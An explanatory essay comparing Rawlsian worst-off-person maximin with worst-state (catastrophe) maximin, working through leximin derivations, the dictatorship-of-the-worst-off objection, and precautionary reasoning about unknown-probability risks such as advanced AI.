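# Judging AI futures by their worst-off person or by their worst total outcome: two maximin rules compared

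## Two different rules called maximin

Maximin ranks things by the worst that each contains, so the best is the one whose worst part is least bad. The name is short for *maximum minimorum*, the greatest of the minima. Economists and philosophers use it for two different rules. One is about fairness between people, and ranks societies or whole worlds by how the worst-off person in each fares. The other is about risk, and ranks actions by the worst result each might bring. Both matter to people thinking about advanced AI, because the futures they discuss range from very good lives for everyone to extinction or worse, and their estimates of the odds differ enormously. Someone who wants to "go by the worst case" may mean either rule, and the two can lead to opposite choices.

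### Options, outcomes and welfare

Decision theorists usually lay out a choice as a table. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat. The rows are the person's options, living on the boat or staying in the home town. The columns are facts outside the person's control, here whether the boat is seaworthy. Each cell holds the outcome of that row's option in that column's case. The first row contains life on a boat without storm damage and life on a boat with it, and both cells of the second row contain life as usual.

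Larger choices fit the same table. An *option* is something a chooser can do, such as building advanced AI or pausing its development. A *state of the world* is one way that facts outside the chooser's control might turn out, for example that the available methods for controlling advanced AI work. An *outcome* is the complete world, including everyone who lives in it, that results from one option in one state. The only uncertainty is therefore about which state obtains.

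Ranking outcomes requires a measure of how people fare in them. *Lifetime welfare* is a number for how good or bad a whole life is for the person who lives it. Lives above zero, the *neutral level*, are worth living, and lives below it are not. A life at +80 is very good, a life at +1 is barely worth living, and a life at −100 is dreadful. Nobody can measure lives this finely, but the numbers make the rules exact.

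### How the two came to share a name

Both rules owe much of their fame in ethics to *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; revised from the 1971 edition), by the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what principles should govern the basic institutions of a society, and approached the question through a thought experiment called the *original position*. Free and rational people meet to choose, once and for all, the principles of justice for the society they will live in. They choose behind a *veil of ignorance*. They all know the general facts of economics and psychology, but none of them knows their own class, talents, idea of a good life, taste for risk or generation. Each wants to do well and takes no interest in how the others do. Rawls held that whatever they agree on is fair, because nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage.

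He argued that they would agree on two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. This last requirement, the *difference principle*, is the model for the fairness rule.

The rule about risk is meant to explain why self-interested people behind a veil would choose it. *Maximin rule of choice* (Mandle 2015) describes this rule as finding the worst possible outcome of each option, then taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Rawls illustrated the rule with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

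| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The worst results are a loss of 700 dollars, a loss of 800 and a gain of 500, so the rule picks decision 3. If the odds are equal, decision 3 also has the highest average, so the table doesn't show how cautious the rule is. In another of his examples, which does show this, one choice pays either 0 or *n*, and the other pays either 1/*n* or 1. The rule favours the second choice however large *n* gets. If *n* is a million, someone following the rule would give up a chance of a million to be sure of getting at least a millionth.

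Rawls agreed that the rule is a poor guide in general. He thought it plausible only in unusual situations, where the chooser has no sound basis for probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the minimum the rule secures, and faces alternatives whose worst results are intolerable. He thought the original position has these features to a high degree. The parties cannot say how likely they are to end up at the bottom. The two principles guarantee them a satisfactory minimum, while maximising total or average welfare might, under some conditions, permit serfdom or other serious losses of liberty.

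So Rawls used a rule for risk to argue for principles that include a rule for fairness, and inside the original position the two are very hard to tell apart. People behind the veil do not know who they will be, so each position in society is a possible outcome for them, and the worst outcome is to be the worst-off person. With the society held fixed, the minimum over states therefore equals the minimum over people. A lecturer at Pomona College explains the choice rule to students as comparing the worst possible lives under each set of principles, and that description also fits the fairness rule.

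Readers have treated the two rules as one ever since. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, this is a natural assumption because both rules maximise a minimum. Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, find two defences of the difference principle in Rawls's book. One is a direct moral argument. The other, which is better known, uses the original position to derive maximin as a standard for societies from maximin as a standard for rational choice.

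The economist John Harsanyi attacked that deduction in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he argued that rational people in the original position, with no idea of the odds, should treat every position in society as equally likely, and that they would then choose the principle of highest average welfare. If Harsanyi is right, the argument from the original position fails, though the difference principle could still be correct for some other reason.

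In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called the maximin criterion of equity and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and set out to give reasons for the first that do not depend on the second. His terminology makes the distinction harder to follow, because "maximin criterion" means the fairness principle in the 1974 article, but in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* he wanted the phrase kept for the choice rule alone. This was partly because he worried that the name would make the difference principle look like a product of extreme risk aversion.

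According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later accepted that the choice rule cannot justify the difference principle by itself. A rival society could secure the basic liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum income, and then maximise average welfare. Even its worst position would be tolerable, so choosing between it and a society governed by the difference principle does not call for extreme caution.

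### The two rules in words and symbols

Longer names keep the rules apart. *Worst-off-person maximin* is a rule for outcomes: one outcome is better than another if its worst-off person has higher lifetime welfare. Write uᵢ(x) for the lifetime welfare of person i in outcome x. Then

x is better than y if minᵢ uᵢ(x) > minᵢ uᵢ(y).

*Worst-state maximin*, or catastrophe maximin, is a rule for options: one option is better than another if its worst possible outcome has a higher total of welfare. Write W(a, s) for the total welfare Σᵢ uᵢ in the outcome that option a produces in state s. Then

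a is better than b if minₛ W(a, s) > minₛ W(b, s).

The first formula takes a minimum over the people inside one world. The second takes a minimum over states, and individual people affect the result only through the sum. Neither formula includes probabilities, so under worst-state maximin a very unlikely state can determine the choice just as a likely one can.

Neither formula is quite what Rawls held. His difference principle is for the basic institutions of a society and applies only once the equal liberties are in place. It compares the prospects of representative members of social classes, measured in *primary goods* such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, whereas worst-off-person maximin compares the welfare of single individuals. Rawls also rejected the idea that moral principles must hold for all possible worlds, so a strange result about an imaginary world may count against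 worst-off-person maximin without counting against the difference principle. The people who use the choice rule in the original position are protecting their own shares, not adding up everyone's welfare.

Worst-state maximin also needs a separate way to rank outcomes, because "the worst that could happen" has no definite meaning without one. The formula above ranks them by total welfare, but average welfare could be used instead. Rawls noted that the two are equivalent while the population stays constant and differ when it changes. Worst-off-person maximin could also rank the outcomes, and the chooser would then take the option that makes the lowest individual welfare in any state as high as possible.

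Ranking outcomes by their worst-off person requires less information about how well off people are than ranking them by their total. To find the worst-off person, one needs to know only who is lowest, not by how much, which Rawls counted as an advantage of the difference principle. A total requires a common unit for everyone's gains and losses.

Worst-off-person maximin has the opposite gap. It ranks finished outcomes but has no rule for choosing between gambles on them. Mongin and Pivato use two policies for a society of two people to show why this matters. The figures are incomes, and the bad state has a probability of 0.3.

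| | Bad state | Good state |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A, person 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Policy A, person 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Policy B, person 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Policy B, person 2 | 2 | 2 |

Person 1 may suffer bad luck, perhaps an illness, and policy B partly insures against it. A society that wants to favour its worst-off member can compare the policies in two ways. It can work out each person's expected income and then take the lower figure. Under A both people expect 2.5, while under B they expect 2.4 and 2, so A wins. Or it can take the lower income in each state and then average across states, weighting by probability. The lower incomes are −1 and 2.5 under A, which average 1.45, and 1 and 2 under B, which average 1.7, so B wins.

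Both methods put the worst-off first, but they lead to different conclusions about the policy. Mongin and Pivato recommend a mixture of the two. They also consider ignoring the probabilities and comparing the lowest number anywhere in each policy, −1 against 1, but think this is too crude for a society that can estimate the risk. Someone can therefore accept worst-off-person maximin without accepting maximin about risk, and still weigh every gamble by its probabilities.

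### Five worlds

Five imaginary worlds make the rules easier to compare. The numbers are made up for the comparison and are not forecasts of what AI will bring. Each populated world contains ten billion people.

| World | Who lives in it | Lowest lifetime welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | everyone at +80 | +80 | 800 billion |
| F | everyone at +80 except one person at −100 | −100 | 800 billion minus 180 |
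| D | everyone at +1 | +1 | 10 billion |
| M | everyone at −99 | −99 | −990 billion |
| E | no one | none | 0 |

F differs from G in only one person's life. Moving that person from +80 to −100 lowers the total of 800 billion by only 180, but it lowers the minimum from the highest figure in its column to the lowest. That person is slightly worse off than anybody in M, where everyone's life is terrible. E is the *empty world*, an outcome that contains no one with welfare. Its total is zero because there is nothing to add, and it has no lowest life.

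Now suppose someone must choose between two options. The first leads to G in one state and to M in another, and the second leads to D in both. Under worst-state maximin, they should take the second option, because its worst total is +10 billion and the first option's is −990 billion. Worst-off-person maximin ranks G above D and D above M, but that ranking alone doesn't determine whether the chance of G is worth the risk of M.

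## Ranking outcomes by their worst-off person

Rawls designed the difference principle for a much narrower purpose than ranking worlds like G, F, D and M. It governs what he called the *basic structure*, which is the political constitution and the main economic and social arrangements taken together as one scheme. His examples include competitive markets, private ownership of the means of production, legal protection for freedom of thought and the monogamous family. He concentrated on these institutions because they strongly affect how people's lives are likely to go.

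Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, discusses a tax example from Rawls's late book *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*, which divides society into a more and a less advantaged group and compares their income and wealth after tax. If taxes and transfers remove every difference in earnings, the groups end up equal but poor, because people have little incentive to develop and use their skills. As the tax rate comes down, both groups gain at first. Under the difference principle, the best tax rate is the one at which the less advantaged group's income is highest. Cutting taxes further would raise average income for a while, but only the more advantaged would benefit.

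Rawls defended stopping at that rate by appeal to reciprocity, since beyond it the better-off gain at the expense of the worse-off. Otsuka objects that this defence depends on the order of the comparisons. The tax rate with the highest average income also leaves both groups better off than equal division would, and moving from that rate to Rawls's helps one group by hurting the other. Otsuka tries to repair the argument with a more personal idea of reciprocity, which takes account of whether particular people are worse off than they could have been. Even if the repair works, the argument is about dividing what people produce together. It gives no obvious reason to judge a whole world by one person whose misery has nothing to do with that division.

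### From one society to whole worlds

Economists have since turned the principle into a rule for ranking any two distributions of welfare. The rule leaves out the equal liberties, so it ranks a world without political freedom above a free one if the worst-off person in the unfree world has a slightly better life than the worst-off person in the free one.

This ranking compares the welfare of individuals, not the income and wealth of groups, and the difference matters greatly in World F. The one person at −100 might have full legal rights and an ordinary income, and suffer from a disease that no institution could have prevented. The difference principle would then give no reason to object to F. Even if the principle measured welfare, that person's suffering would barely affect the result as long as it still compared groups. Suppose the least advantaged group is a tenth of the population, or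 one billion people. One member's fall from +80 to −100 would lower the group's average by less than a millionth of a point. Worst-off-person maximin, however, puts F last of the four populated worlds, below M, where everyone is at −99.

### Exact definitions

The definitions are simplest when the outcomes contain the same number of people, as these four worlds do. Populations of different sizes raise further problems, which come later. Zuber (2018), in *Population-adjusted egalitarianism*, begins by listing the welfare levels in each outcome from lowest to highest. Write x₍₁₎ for the lowest level in outcome x, x₍₂₎ for the second lowest, and so on up to x₍ₙ₎. Maximin compares only x₍₁₎ and y₍₁₎, so two outcomes with the same lowest level tie, whatever happens to everyone else. *Leximin*, short for lexical maximin, breaks such ties by looking at the second worst-off, then the third worst-off,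 and so on. If r is the first place at which the two lists differ, then

x is better than y if and only if x₍ᵣ₎ > y₍ᵣ₎.

The outcomes tie only if the lists are identical. Neither rule depends on who occupies which place, so the worst-off person in x may not be the worst-off person in y.

Three possible outcomes for three people might be (2, 5, 9), (2, 6, 6) and (3, 3, 3). Maximin and leximin both rank (3, 3, 3) first. Maximin ties the other two, but leximin puts (2, 6, 6) above (2, 5, 9) because its second worst-off person does better. According to *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Rawls favoured the lexical form of the difference principle where a more specific rule is necessary.

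Maximin implausibly treats (2, 2, 2) and (2, 90, 90) as equally good. Leximin ranks the second higher, but its rankings can reverse suddenly. For any positive ε, however small, leximin ranks (2 + ε, 3) above (2, 9), but when ε is zero it ranks (2, 9) higher. Maximin's ranking doesn't reverse in this case, because the two outcomes tie when ε is zero. The two rules always agree when the lowest levels differ, so leximin also ranks M above F.

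### Hammond Equity

In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond proposed a justification that starts from a conflict between two people. Suppose that outcomes x and y differ only in how these two fare, and that one of them, i, is worse off than the other, j, in both outcomes. *Hammond Equity* is the principle that x is better than y if i does better in x and j does worse (yᵢ < xᵢ < xⱼ < yⱼ). The sizes of the gain and the loss don't matter, so moving from (1, 1,000) to (2, 3) is an improvement, although one person gains 1 and the other loses 997.

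A principle about two people has large consequences for a crowd, because one can apply it repeatedly. Start with four people at (0, 100, 100, 100). Raising the first to 1 while lowering the second to 4 is an improvement, and so are two more steps of the same kind:

(0, 100, 100, 100) → (1, 4, 100, 100) → (2, 4, 4, 100) → (3, 4, 4, 4).

If each outcome is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first. The total has fallen from 300 to 15, and the only person to benefit has gained 3.

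The same procedure leads from F to M. Each step raises the worst-off person, who starts at −100, by a ten-billionth of a point and lowers one other person from +80 to −99. When nobody is left at +80, everyone is at −99 except the worst-off person, who is still a ten-billionth of a point below. Closing that gap helps one person, harms nobody, and produces M. Someone who thinks F is better than M must therefore deny either that every step is an improvement or that a series of improvements always leads to a better outcome.

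Zuber notes that many people consider Hammond Equity too extreme. Using it to argue for leximin also assumes much of the conclusion. In a population of two, Hammond Equity already gives leximin if we add that it is good to benefit someone at nobody's expense and that it doesn't matter which person is which.

### Zuber's derivation of maximin

Zuber therefore looked for weaker premises and proved that a ranking satisfies four of them if and only if it ranks populations of equal size by maximin. Three of the four premises look modest.

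Under the *Suppes-Sen principle*, x is at least as good as y if the person in each place in the list is at least as well off in x as the person in that place in y. If the person in every place is better off in x, x is better. Under *consistency*, if a population is divided into two groups and x is at least as good as y for each group on its own, x is at least as good for both together. If x is better for each group, it is better for both together. *Continuity* rules out jumps like leximin's.

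The fourth premise limits how much the worst-off must give up for the benefit of others. Zuber, who had generations in mind, named it *limited sacrifice for the rich future*. It applies when one person is badly off and any number of others are all equally well off, at a higher level. For every gain to the badly-off person, some smaller loss to each of the others is acceptable, as long as they don't fall below the person they are helping. The acceptable loss may be tiny and may depend on the size of the gain, but it must not depend on how many people bear it.

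An example shows how these premises lead to maximin. Suppose that one person's gain of 10 justifies a loss of 1 for each of the others. Take a society of two people, one at 0 and one at 100, and imagine 90 copies of it, so that 90 people are at 0 and 90 are at 100.

1. Raise one person from 0 to 10 and lower all 90 of the better-off to 99. The fourth premise makes this acceptable for the 91 people it affects. By Consistency, it is still acceptable when one adds the 89 people who stay at 0.
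2. Do the same for a second person at 0, which brings the better-off down to 98.
3. Continue until nobody is left at 0. After 90 rounds, all 180 people are at 10.
4. Consistency also implies that copying two populations the same number of times never changes their ranking. If 180 people at 10 are at least as good as 90 at 0 and 90 at 100, then (10, 10) is at least as good as (0, 100).

The better-off person in the original pair has now lost 90 so that the other could gain 10, although the premise was only about losing 1. If the acceptable loss were a hundredth of a point instead, 9,000 copies would give the same result. A smaller gain makes no difference either, since the premise covers every gain above zero.

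Suppes-Sen then extends the result from these simple cases to any two outcomes with different minimums, so the one with the higher minimum is strictly better. Continuity covers outcomes with the same minimum. For example, any outcome with a minimum of 5 is worse than everyone being slightly above 5 and better than everyone being slightly below it. Because continuity rules out jumps in the ranking, that outcome must tie with everyone being at exactly 5, so all outcomes with a minimum of 5 tie with each other.

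Zuber also proves the theorem with a different fourth premise, *limited sacrifice for the long future*. Under this premise, if one person is better off than everyone else, some fixed loss to that person is acceptable whenever enough of the others gain, even if each gains very little.

A critic would most naturally reject the limit on sacrifice, in either form. Ranking by total welfare satisfies the other three premises, so those premises alone don't require favouring the worst-off. In the first form, the number of people who lose is irrelevant. It may be acceptable for 90 people to lose 1 each so that someone can gain 10, but it is much harder to accept ten billion people losing 1 each for the same gain. If the acceptable loss shrinks quickly enough as the number of losers grows, the proof fails, because every extra copy of the society adds more losers and makes each permitted step smaller.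 In the second form, the number of people who gain is fixed in advance, but their gains can be as small as one likes. If a thousand people each gain a millionth of a point, they gain a thousandth of a point in total, and it isn't clear why that should justify a much larger loss to somebody else.

A critic could also reject Consistency, or at least its implication about copies. According to Asheim and Zuber's *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, a ranking that ignores people's identities and isn't affected by copying either makes a single worst-off person a dictator or gives the same power to an unlimited number of better-off people. Their solution, rank-discounting, gives each person less weight than the next worse-off person. The second worst-off counts for a fixed fraction of the worst-off, the third for that fraction of the second, and so on.

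### Leximin from a ban on adding up small losses

Limits on sacrifice are appealing partly because of cases where adding up people's gains and losses seems wrong. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a technician, Jones, whose arm is under fallen equipment in a television transmitter room. Jones is receiving extremely painful electric shocks, and rescuers can stop them only by cutting off a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought they should do so at once, however many millions are watching.

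Sakamoto (2023) quotes this case in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*. The version revised in January 2025 derives leximin from a general principle of the same kind, *strong non-aggregation*. According to this principle, for any gain to one person, there is some smaller loss that is acceptable to impose on any number of people who remain better off than that person. Sakamoto proves that leximin is the only ranking of equal-sized populations that satisfies this principle and three others: people's identities don't matter, copying populations doesn't change their ranking, and benefiting somebody without harming anyone is always an improvement (*strong Pareto*).

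The proof uses copies much as Zuber's does, starting from the first position where two lists differ. It yields leximin because it assumes strong Pareto instead of Continuity. Maximin violates strong Pareto because it doesn't rank an outcome higher when only the second worst-off person gains. Leximin violates Continuity because a tiny change in the worst-off person's welfare can reverse the ranking of two outcomes.

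Sakamoto treats the theorem as a warning about its premises, because a principle meant to protect Jones from the combined disappointment of football fans ends up ranking a trivial gain for one person above enormous losses for many. According to Sakamoto, Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden showed in 2010 that a weaker principle, which only protects the interests of the very badly off from being outweighed by small losses to the rich, still leads to maximin, perhaps with some way of breaking ties. Their result again assumes that copying makes no difference, and also that it is good to make everyone better off and never bad to narrow a gap between two people without changing their total.

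Giving up the premise about copies leaves room for a compromise, but some compromises are unattractive. Sakamoto tests rank-discounting on a million people, with each person counting about 1 per cent less than the next worse-off person. Almost all the weight falls on the worst-off thousand. In one of Sakamoto's examples, an outcome with a million people at 100 ranks above one with one person at 90, 999 at 100 and the other 999,000 at 300. Sakamoto prefers a mixture of average welfare and a penalty for everyone below some threshold, where the mixture depends on population size. Under this rule, large gains for a big enough share of people can outweigh a small loss to one person, and a large gain for one very badly-off person can outweigh small losses to everyone else.

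### The dictatorship of the worst-off

The strongest objection to maximin and leximin is how they rank worlds like F and M. Gustaf Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, describes a similar pair. In one population, a very large number of people have blissful lives and one person suffers terrible pain. In the other, everybody suffers terrible pain, though slightly less than that one person. Both rules rank the second population higher, and Arrhenius concludes that they impose a "dictatorship of the worst off". Likewise, both rules rank M above F, although almost ten billion people have very good lives in F and everyone lives at −99 in M, because the worst-off person is one point better off in M.

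Arrhenius turns the complaint into a test, the *Non-Extreme Priority Condition*. Compare two additions to whatever other population exists:

- n lives with very high welfare and one life slightly below the neutral level;
- n + 1 lives slightly above the neutral level.

A ranking passes if there is some number n for which the first addition is always at least as good as the second. Suppose that very high welfare is +80 and that the other levels are −1 and +1. If outcomes are ranked by total welfare, one very good life is enough, since 80 − 1 is more than 1 + 1. Under maximin and leximin, no number is enough when everyone else is above −1, so even a trillion people at +80 could not make up for one person being at −1 instead of +1.

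A more general version allows the single life to be at any level. It requires that, for some number n, n very good lives plus one life at that level are at least as good as n lives barely worth living plus one life slightly above that level. The pair F and M is more extreme, because the others in M don't have lives worth living.

It is very hard to justify failing this test. But passing the general version has a troubling consequence, which Arrhenius also works out. If enough very good lives can compensate for a slight loss to one person, one can repeat the trade until that person's life is dreadful, and then start on another person. Given any number of dreadful lives, some larger number of very good ones will make the whole population at least as good as an equally large one where everybody is slightly above neutral. Arrhenius doesn't find this clearly wrong if the dreadful lives are a tiny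 fraction of many billions. He quotes Alastair Norcross, who compares this to speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would save many lives each year, but it is far from obvious that the country is wrong not to have one, even though the benefit of driving faster is mostly convenience.

The comparison with road deaths is weaker than it looks, because most people who die on the roads also benefited from being able to drive fast and took a small risk in return, while the person at −100 in F gets nothing from the happiness of the others. Still, someone can oppose that trade without accepting the opposite one, in which ten billion people give up good lives for terrible ones and the sufferer is barely better off.

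A rule can also favour the worst-off without giving them absolute priority. On the *Priority View*, as Arrhenius describes it, a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is, but enough gains to others can outweigh it. A crude version would count every point below the neutral level ten times, so F would score about 800 billion and M about minus 9.9 trillion. The drawback of such weights is that enough football fans can outweigh Jones. In *On the Possibility of Nonaggregative Priority for the Worst Off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2008) asked whether any theory avoids both leximin's absolute priority and the opposite problem of putting tiny benefits to enough extremely affluent people first.

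### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's reply

Harsanyi objected to absolute priority 25 years before Arrhenius, using more familiar situations. In one example from *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, a doctor has two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully if treated. The other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with treatment. Harsanyi thought the difference principle favours treating the cancer patient, who is worse off, while common sense favours treating the otherwise healthy one.

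Under worst-off-person maximin, who should get the drug depends on how well each patient's whole life goes. If the cancer patient is 85 and has lived well, and the other patient is 20, an early death might make the younger patient's life the worse of the two, in which case the younger patient should get the drug. If they are the same age and the cancer patient's life is worse whoever gets the drug, maximin does give it to the cancer patient, which is the result Harsanyi criticised.

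Another of his examples is closer to F and M. An extremely expensive treatment would very slightly help one person with a severe intellectual disability, but society could pay for it only by denying higher education to some of its most brilliant members. Absolute priority for the worst-off requires society to fund the treatment, however many students lose their education and however much they want it.

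Harsanyi reports that Rawls accepted such implications and defended them with Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi found this defense forced, because refusing someone a resource they have no prior claim to isn't using them for anything. If it were, denying many people something very important to give one person a minor benefit would use those people even more.

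Rawls replied in 1974 that the maximin criterion is not meant for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. He called it "a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi answered in a postscript that the examples have nothing to do with scale. A country also has to decide whether to give scarce medical resources to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that decision affects several hundred thousand people. If the right principle changes above a certain number of people, Rawls needed to explain what sets that number.

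Harsanyi is right that size alone can't make the difference. Rawls has a better defence, which is that his principle governs the basic structure of society and leaves many other decisions open, including some that affect a great many people. This defence is incomplete, because the way a country pays for medical care and education is arguably part of its basic structure. Someone who ranks whole worlds by their worst-off person can't use it at all, because that ranking isn't restricted to institutions or groups. They also can't dismiss a case involving everyone who ever lives as small-scale.

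## Ranking by the worst total outcome, and where the two rules disagree

Harsanyi's examples of the patients and the students are not a problem for worst-state maximin, because the rule adds up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then ranks options by their lowest total. It therefore gives a tiny benefit to a very badly-off person no priority over a large benefit to someone else, but it is extremely risk-averse.

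Suppose again that a gamble leads to G (everyone at +80) if things go well and to M (everyone at −99) if they go badly, while a safe option leads to D (everyone at +1) either way. Worst-state maximin favours the safe option even if the chance of M is one in a billion. At those odds, the gamble's expected total is almost 800 billion, about 80 times the total of D.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a worst-case rule for a much smaller set of choices. He was looking for a sensible core in the *precautionary principle*, the idea from environmental law that, roughly, society should act against a serious threat before scientists have established how likely it is. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) reports that Gardiner named his version the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. It takes Rawls's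 conditions for using maximin and applies them to public policy.

On this view, precaution is reasonable when the odds are unknown, gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little, and the less cautious options could have intolerable outcomes. In Gardiner's example, one choice leads to either getting 100 dollars or being shot, and the other leads to either getting 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. When the odds are unknown, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra 50 dollars.

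If nobody knows the odds of M, the choice between the gamble and the safe option meets two of these conditions. It fails the condition about gains, because moving from D to G would turn ten billion barely worthwhile lives into very good ones. If the safe option instead put everyone at +78, all the conditions would plausibly hold, because the gamble could then raise each person's welfare by 2 or lower it by 177.

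The condition about gains is hard to combine with a ranking by total welfare. Someone behind Rawls's veil may care little about becoming rich once a decent life is certain. But in a total, a point of welfare above the guaranteed minimum counts as much as a point below it, so the possible gains are unimportant only if they are small.

Gardiner also required the threat to be realistic. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) reports an argument by Neil Manson that shows why. Manson compared acting on the mere possibility of catastrophe with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. For all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason. Likewise, any precaution might conceivably cause a catastrophe. If both options could end equally badly, worst-state maximin ranks them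 equally and gives no guidance.

Requiring evidence for a threat solves this problem, but Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence the principle requires, the less it applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for.

Gardiner thought that climate change meets his conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Steigleder and colleagues disagree, arguing that nobody knows in enough detail what a working energy system without carbon emissions would look like, or how to build one in time. A government that moves quickly may lose office to one that does nothing, or drive polluting industries abroad, and some of the measures may carry catastrophic risks themselves. If they are right, the cautious option lacks the tolerable worst case that Rawls's argument requires. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) attacks the idea of a core principle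 more directly, on the ground that precaution in navigation consists of many different practices that nobody can place on one scale from weak to strong.

### Sunstein on unknown odds

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has examined whether regulators should use maximin under *Knightian uncertainty*, where people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. One of his examples is the belief that AI creates a risk of catastrophe, including human extinction, whose probability is unknown. He asks on what basis anyone could say whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent.

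Economists have often objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes known odds, which don't exist under Knightian uncertainty. Milton Friedman, following L. J. Savage, denied that such situations exist, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that this wouldn't show that the dogs know how likely anything is.

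He takes the drawbacks of caution more seriously. Removing the worst dangers of AI might also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and income. A society that spends heavily to remove one potential catastrophe of unknown probability may have nothing left to spend on a less severe but still extremely bad hazard that has a 90 per cent chance of happening.

Sunstein therefore recommends looking at how much worse the worst case is and how much caution would give up. Suppose that one option could turn out at 10 or −5 and another at 15 or −6. Maximin favours the first, but that is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal, for example if it is the difference between life and death. He thinks maximin is reasonable when the worst case is much worse than the alternative and caution gives up little. In harder cases no simple rule will do, though he still considers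 it reasonable to take strong precautions against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability.

The best reply is that this kind of weighing reintroduces probabilities. Sunstein imagines a technology that could bring net benefits of 2 billion dollars a year or a net loss of 10 million, and suggests that regulators might reasonably allow it. But if those are the only two possibilities and a ban brings nothing, allowing the technology has the higher expected benefit only if the chance of the loss is below about 99.5 per cent. Someone who finds the choice easy is presumably confident that the chance is below that level. This is a very weak judgment about likelihood, but someone in complete ignorance couldn't make it. Sunstein accepts that complete ignorance of the odds is rare and that regulators can often give at least a range.

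### Can a cautious rule take likelihood into account?

Because worst-state maximin ignores likelihood, it can give strange rankings. Suppose two options both lead to either G or M, but the chance of M is one in a million under one and 99 per cent under the other. The rule ranks them equally because their worst outcomes are the same.

A precautionary principle that favours the less likely catastrophe avoids this result. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that such principles are incoherent because they conflict with other plausible requirements on choice. Critics replied that his proofs assumed too much, for example that people can compare every pair of options. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, removes most of those assumptions. Stewart's proofs require only that the chooser counts at least one option in any set as acceptable, even if some likelihoods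 and some values cannot be compared.

Stewart's first theorem concerns the principle that an option is unacceptable if it is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, and that both are acceptable if they are equally likely to do so. An example with two catastrophes shows the problem with this principle.

| | A billion people die | A million people die | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2% | 1% | 97% |
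| Option 2 | 1% | 2% | 97% |

Both options have a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the principle makes both acceptable. But option 2 is option 1 with the two catastrophes exchanged, so that the worse one is less likely. Peterson and Stewart also assume that such an exchange makes an option better, which contradicts the principle because it would leave option 2 as the only acceptable choice.

A defender of precaution can easily avoid this problem by giving up the part about equal likelihood, since two options can be equally likely to end in catastrophe and still differ in how bad the catastrophe would be. Stewart acknowledges that a defender might appeal to other considerations in such cases. Worst-state maximin cannot be defended this way, because it ties the two options in the table and so violates the requirement about exchanges by itself.

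The second theorem uses a weaker principle. It applies when two options could each end in one catastrophe, the catastrophes are comparably bad, and neither is negligibly unlikely. An option is then unacceptable if it is sufficiently more likely than the other to end in catastrophe. Stewart shows that this principle conflicts with allowing even one trade-off, meaning a pair of options with the same possible outcomes where the one sufficiently more likely to bring catastrophe is still acceptable. The proof takes one step, because the principle makes that option unacceptable.

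Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, had already strengthened Peterson's result, and used the example of AI to show how common such trade-offs are. He wrote that most people who know about the catastrophic risks of AI still support research on it because they expect benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and more accurate medical diagnoses.

Boyer (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, objected that Peterson's version of the premise about trade-offs assumes people can weigh catastrophes against ordinary benefits, which many supporters of precaution deny. Stewart responds that his own version requires only one acceptable trade-off, and that an option can be acceptable even if nobody can say how it compares with the alternative.

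This answers the objection about comparison, but a defender of strict precaution can still reject every such trade-off without contradiction. Stefánsson considers that position too implausible to discuss seriously. The theorem is therefore better evidence that strict precaution is hard to accept than that it is incoherent. The theorem also doesn't count against worst-state maximin. That rule ranks any two options with the same possible outcomes equally, so it violates the theorem's precautionary principle and accepts the trade-off.

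Stefánsson's results don't extend to complete ignorance, where nobody can even say which of two outcomes is more likely. Worst-state maximin is most plausible there, though Stefánsson thinks we are almost never in that position.

Stewart explores a compromise that Isaac Levi and others developed. It replaces a single probability with the set of all probabilities that the evidence permits, then proceeds in two steps.

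1. Discard any option that doesn't have the highest expected value under at least one permitted probability.
2. Among the options that remain, find the lowest expected value of each across the permitted probabilities, and choose the option for which this figure is highest.

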